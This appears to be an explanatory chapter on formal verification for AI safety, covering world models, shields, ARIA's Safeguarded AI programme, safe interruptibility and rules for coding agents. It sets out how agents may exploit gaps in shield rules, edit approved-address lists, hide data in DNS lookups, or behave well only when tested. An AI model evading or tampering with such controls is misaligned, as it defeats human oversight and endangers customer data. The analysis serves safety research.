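The agents in these tests could use only the tools their developers had given them. A coding agent with network access can write new programs, install other people's software and send data to any computer that accepts it. Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees to such agents by giving the verifier a much larger model of the world. Critics reply that nobody can model people, biology or society accurately enough for the proofs to mean much.

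### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. This evidence may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model can leave out most of the world, but it must cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

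A shield is a small instance of this scheme. For the hot-water tank, the abstraction is the world model, the limits on the water level and the valve are the specification, and the algorithm that computes the winning region is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The tank's specification belongs on level 3 of 7, which is for hand-written specifications of limited properties. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in any context. The tank's verifier is already on level 9 of 10, because it proves that the probability of failure is zero under the model. The proposal therefore needs far larger world models and specifications than a shield, but not a much stronger kind of proof.

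The case for seeking guarantees starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Tests also can't rule out that a system behaves well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports calculating risks in advance, but it supports proofs less strongly because bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins.

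*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the checks into hardware. Programs would carry a proof that they meet a specification, and chips would run only programs that have one. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would likewise require a proof before acting. A terrorist group using AI to make and spread a virus would then face a check at every stage.

The central argument for guarantees is that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, and cannot prove a false theorem. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked.

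Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything less than a proof is unsafe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This argument works for a computer with finitely many states and a complete description. For the physical world, the axioms are a world model, and a missing proof may only mean that the world model is too cautious, as when the tank's shield overestimates the inflow.

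### What nobody can model yet

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other applications, a DNA synthesiser that rejects any sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecular structures cause disease, but biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that this kind of proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

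Better physics would not be enough either, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of the cells it meets, which nobody can derive from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest inferring such facts from data while allowing cautiously for uncertainty. The resulting risk estimate may be useful, but like the intervals behind a learned shield, it is only as good as the data.

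*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Revision of physics seems a minor problem compared with the problems biology poses. Engineers usually know enough physics to predict what a pump will do, but they often don't know how worn it is or who will switch it on.

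The effects of a chatbot's advice are harder to model than those of a pump, because whether the advice does harm depends on who reads it, what they already believe and what they do next. Some harms also can't be written as a forbidden state. Suppose an agent writes an article that quotes a politician accurately but out of context. Every sentence is true, and the damage builds up gradually as people read and share the article, so a safety automaton has no clear point at which to enter its error state.

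A designer could instead forbid something measurable, such as publishing articles that fact-checkers have rated false. But an agent that optimises strongly can obey such a rule and still do the damage the rule was meant to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that specifications for capable planners may have to be very accurate. They also use "safety" in a broader sense than the formal one, so a runtime monitor alone can't enforce some of their specifications. For example, in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A monitor can't observe that alternative, so the comparison has to come from the world model.

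A correct proof may describe a different system from the one in use. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot directly check that it is the program described in the proof. A DNA synthesiser may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. Tegmark and Omohundro want tamper-proof hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when somebody interferes with it, but they list formal models of tamper detection among the problems still to be solved. Ammann also treats the link between a proof and the system it describes as an open problem.

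### How supporters reply

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the objection about complexity applies to every approach to AI safety, because all of them rely on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false. Operators can also choose measures that need fewer assumptions, such as giving an agent no network access.

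They add that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires accurate prediction. If such an AI is possible, an accurate world model should be possible too. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

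A more practical reply is to model people cautiously instead of accurately. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. Shields treat wind and opponents this way. The approach works if the set has useful limits. The robot arm in the previous experiments can work near people because human hands have a maximum speed, but what somebody may do after reading an email has no comparable limit. If the model allows every possible reaction, almost any email could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to block almost all of them.

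The model can also include its own chance of being wrong. If this chance is at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is the chance of an error at each step, an agent has a 99.9% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error when ε is one in a million, but only a 37% chance when ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and there may be no data for estimating it when an agent does something new.

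Supporters can also limit the guarantee to the agent's interface with the world. The highest level of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models uses no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Rules about an agent's own messages can reach this level. For example, "The agent never sends a message to an address outside the approved list" can hold whatever the recipients are like. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly point out that it is easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Such rules are much easier to guarantee because they don't cover what happens after a permitted message or login.

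### Whether AI can write the models and proofs

The amount of work required has always limited formal verification. Writing and verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took enormous effort. The result was useful, since seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers in a US defence research programme, even on a manned helicopter. But according to Ammann, the effort needed for proofs has grown steeply with system size.

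Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove this obstacle. The share of theorems in the Metamath library that automatic provers could prove had already risen from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. As a sign of further progress, Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The test shows that an AI can write a lot of working software, but not that it can prove the software correct. Soteria and interwhen provide more direct, small-scale evidence, because their language models write plans or code that a formal verifier then accepts.

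AI is likely to help most with finding proofs, because a checker automatically rejects every wrong one. The checker can miss a wrong specification or world model, so people have to find these errors by reading, testing or comparing the model with data, as He and colleagues did with Soteria's rules. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants to use AI to show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

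Help from AI may also come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace neural networks with verified code that does the same job, which requires extracting what the networks have learned. They concede that an AI may not be able to extract and explain its own knowledge until it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers believe that by then it would be too late to make AI safe. A second AI that studies the first one's network might extract the knowledge earlier. Ammann still considers how much AI can contribute an open question, because it depends on how reliable and steerable the models remain.

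### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing the proposal since 2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched the programme and was its first director. The plan was to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Nine teams across the UK received funding in April 2025 to develop quantitative guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

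That November, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI for this work. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple says that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools for modelling and verification. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

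ARIA's programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by verifying the software that AI-assisted hackers might attack. One reason is technical. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme page, states that the speed of AI progress falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one developer's model offers little protection if anyone can use an equally capable model without one. The other reason is political. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

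*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written from ARIA's perspective, asks whether AI can make proofs practical for industrial software. It offered £20 million for projects that work in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The funding page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists a further round, open from 4 September to 31 October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027.

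Nothing in this account suggests that the proofs failed. But a verified firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration, would test whether AI reduces the work needed for verification, not whether anyone can model people or biology. The first physical projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing and may provide some evidence about larger models. ARIA has stopped pursuing the gatekeeper as its main goal, so the programme is unlikely to settle the dispute over open-ended agents.

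The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker also thinks that using verified tools instead of generally capable AI is uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues would partly agree with the first point, since they recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing and interpretability.

### What the agent makes of the rule

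A guarantee about an agent's actions does not cover its aims. In the convergence proof for shielded learning, the shield and the environment together form a new MDP, in which the agent learns to maximize reward. The agent treats the shield as part of the environment, like a wall or a slippery floor. If a gap in the shield's rules leads to more reward, a good learner will tend to find it.

Suppose a company lets its coding agent connect only to approved addresses to keep customer data private, and one of those addresses is a public code-hosting site. The rule permits the agent to upload the customer database there, even if it does so only to finish a task faster. If the agent can edit the list of approved addresses, doing so may also increase its reward. The proof of correctness assumes that such tampering doesn't happen, but the reward does not discourage it.

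Overriding an agent can also change how it behaves in other situations. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which brings a higher reward. When it rains, an operator stops the robot and takes it indoors. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

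Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose the robot gets 5 points for sorting, 10 for carrying a box, and 2 if the operator takes it indoors, which happens on 90% of its trips outside. Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from the action that actually follows, so its estimate approaches 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. This is less than the 5 points for sorting, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, so its estimate approaches 10 and the robot keeps going outside whenever it is free to choose.

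Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody were going to override it. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. The proof requires several conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate decreases at a suitable speed.
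- The agent keeps trying every action in every state. The probability of an override may approach 1, but slowly enough that each action still gets through infinitely often.

A strict shield violates the last condition because it blocks every unsafe action. In the example, a robot that never carries a box from outside can't learn that doing so is worth 10. A coding agent also violates the first condition, since it can't undo publishing a password. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, which the result for Q-learning doesn't cover.

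Even if all the theorem's conditions held, they would not make an agent share the rule's purpose. A safely interruptible agent has not learned to avoid or seek overrides, so it has one less incentive to tamper with the shield, but it still prefers the action that the operator keeps blocking. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore cite this work as an example of methods that make an AI safer without ensuring that it behaves safely.

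### The five assumptions applied to a coding agent

One example is a coding agent that may run any program inside a container, a closed-off part of a computer. It reads web pages, installs packages and publishes code. The following table applies the five assumptions of the classical theorem to two rules for this agent. The first permits connections only to approved addresses, and the second forbids helping anyone break into somebody else's computer.

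| Assumption | Approved addresses only | No help with break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every action passes through the shield | Met in part | Met in part |
| 2. The labels are true | Can be met | Not met |
| 3. The abstraction covers all real behaviour | Can be met | Not met |
| 4. The rule is a safety specification | Can be met | Met in part |
| 5. A safe action always exists | Can be met | Met in part |

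Checking tool calls is not enough for the first assumption, because a single approved call can start a program that opens thousands of connections. The shield has to sit where data leaves the container, and it must also cover indirect routes, such as data hidden in DNS lookups. Engineers can build a single exit, and seL4 shows that they can verify important parts of the software underneath. But most containers rely on a large, unverified operating system, and in 2026 agents reached outside systems despite restrictions. For the second rule, code the agent has published may also run later on computers the shield doesn't control.

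The labels for the address rule are exact because the shield can read the destination from the data it forwards. A label such as "this code helps an attacker" depends on both what the code does and who uses it, since security testers and attackers may run the same program to find weak passwords. A language model can classify such code, but without a proof that the classification is correct.

For the third assumption, the address rule needs almost no abstraction because it holds no matter how other computers respond. The rule against break-ins needs a model of those computers, their weaknesses and their users. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with at most billions of states, but a single five-byte file can have about 1.1 trillion different contents. An engineer can leave out many details, but nobody knows which details of the internet are irrelevant to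 break-ins.

A forbidden connection violates the address rule at a definite moment, which makes the rule a safety specification. A break-in also happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, so "no break-in ever occurs" would be a safety specification too. The word "help" is difficult because applying it requires determining whether the break-in would have happened without the agent. An operator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on scanning other computers for weaknesses, but this also stops legitimate security work.

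The fifth assumption holds for the address rule because the shield can always refuse a connection. Refusing is less reliable as a fallback once the agent's work affects other people. If the agent has switched off a server's old password check but not yet installed the new one, stopping it leaves the server open to attackers. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup system for such cases. They also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. For the server, somebody would have to define that safe state before the agent begins and make sure the backup can reach it from every intermediate step.

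Dantas and colleagues found no approach for language-model agents that is sound, complete and scalable, captures the meaning of its rules, and leaves the agent useful. The address rule avoids most of these difficulties because a violation is visible in a single connection.
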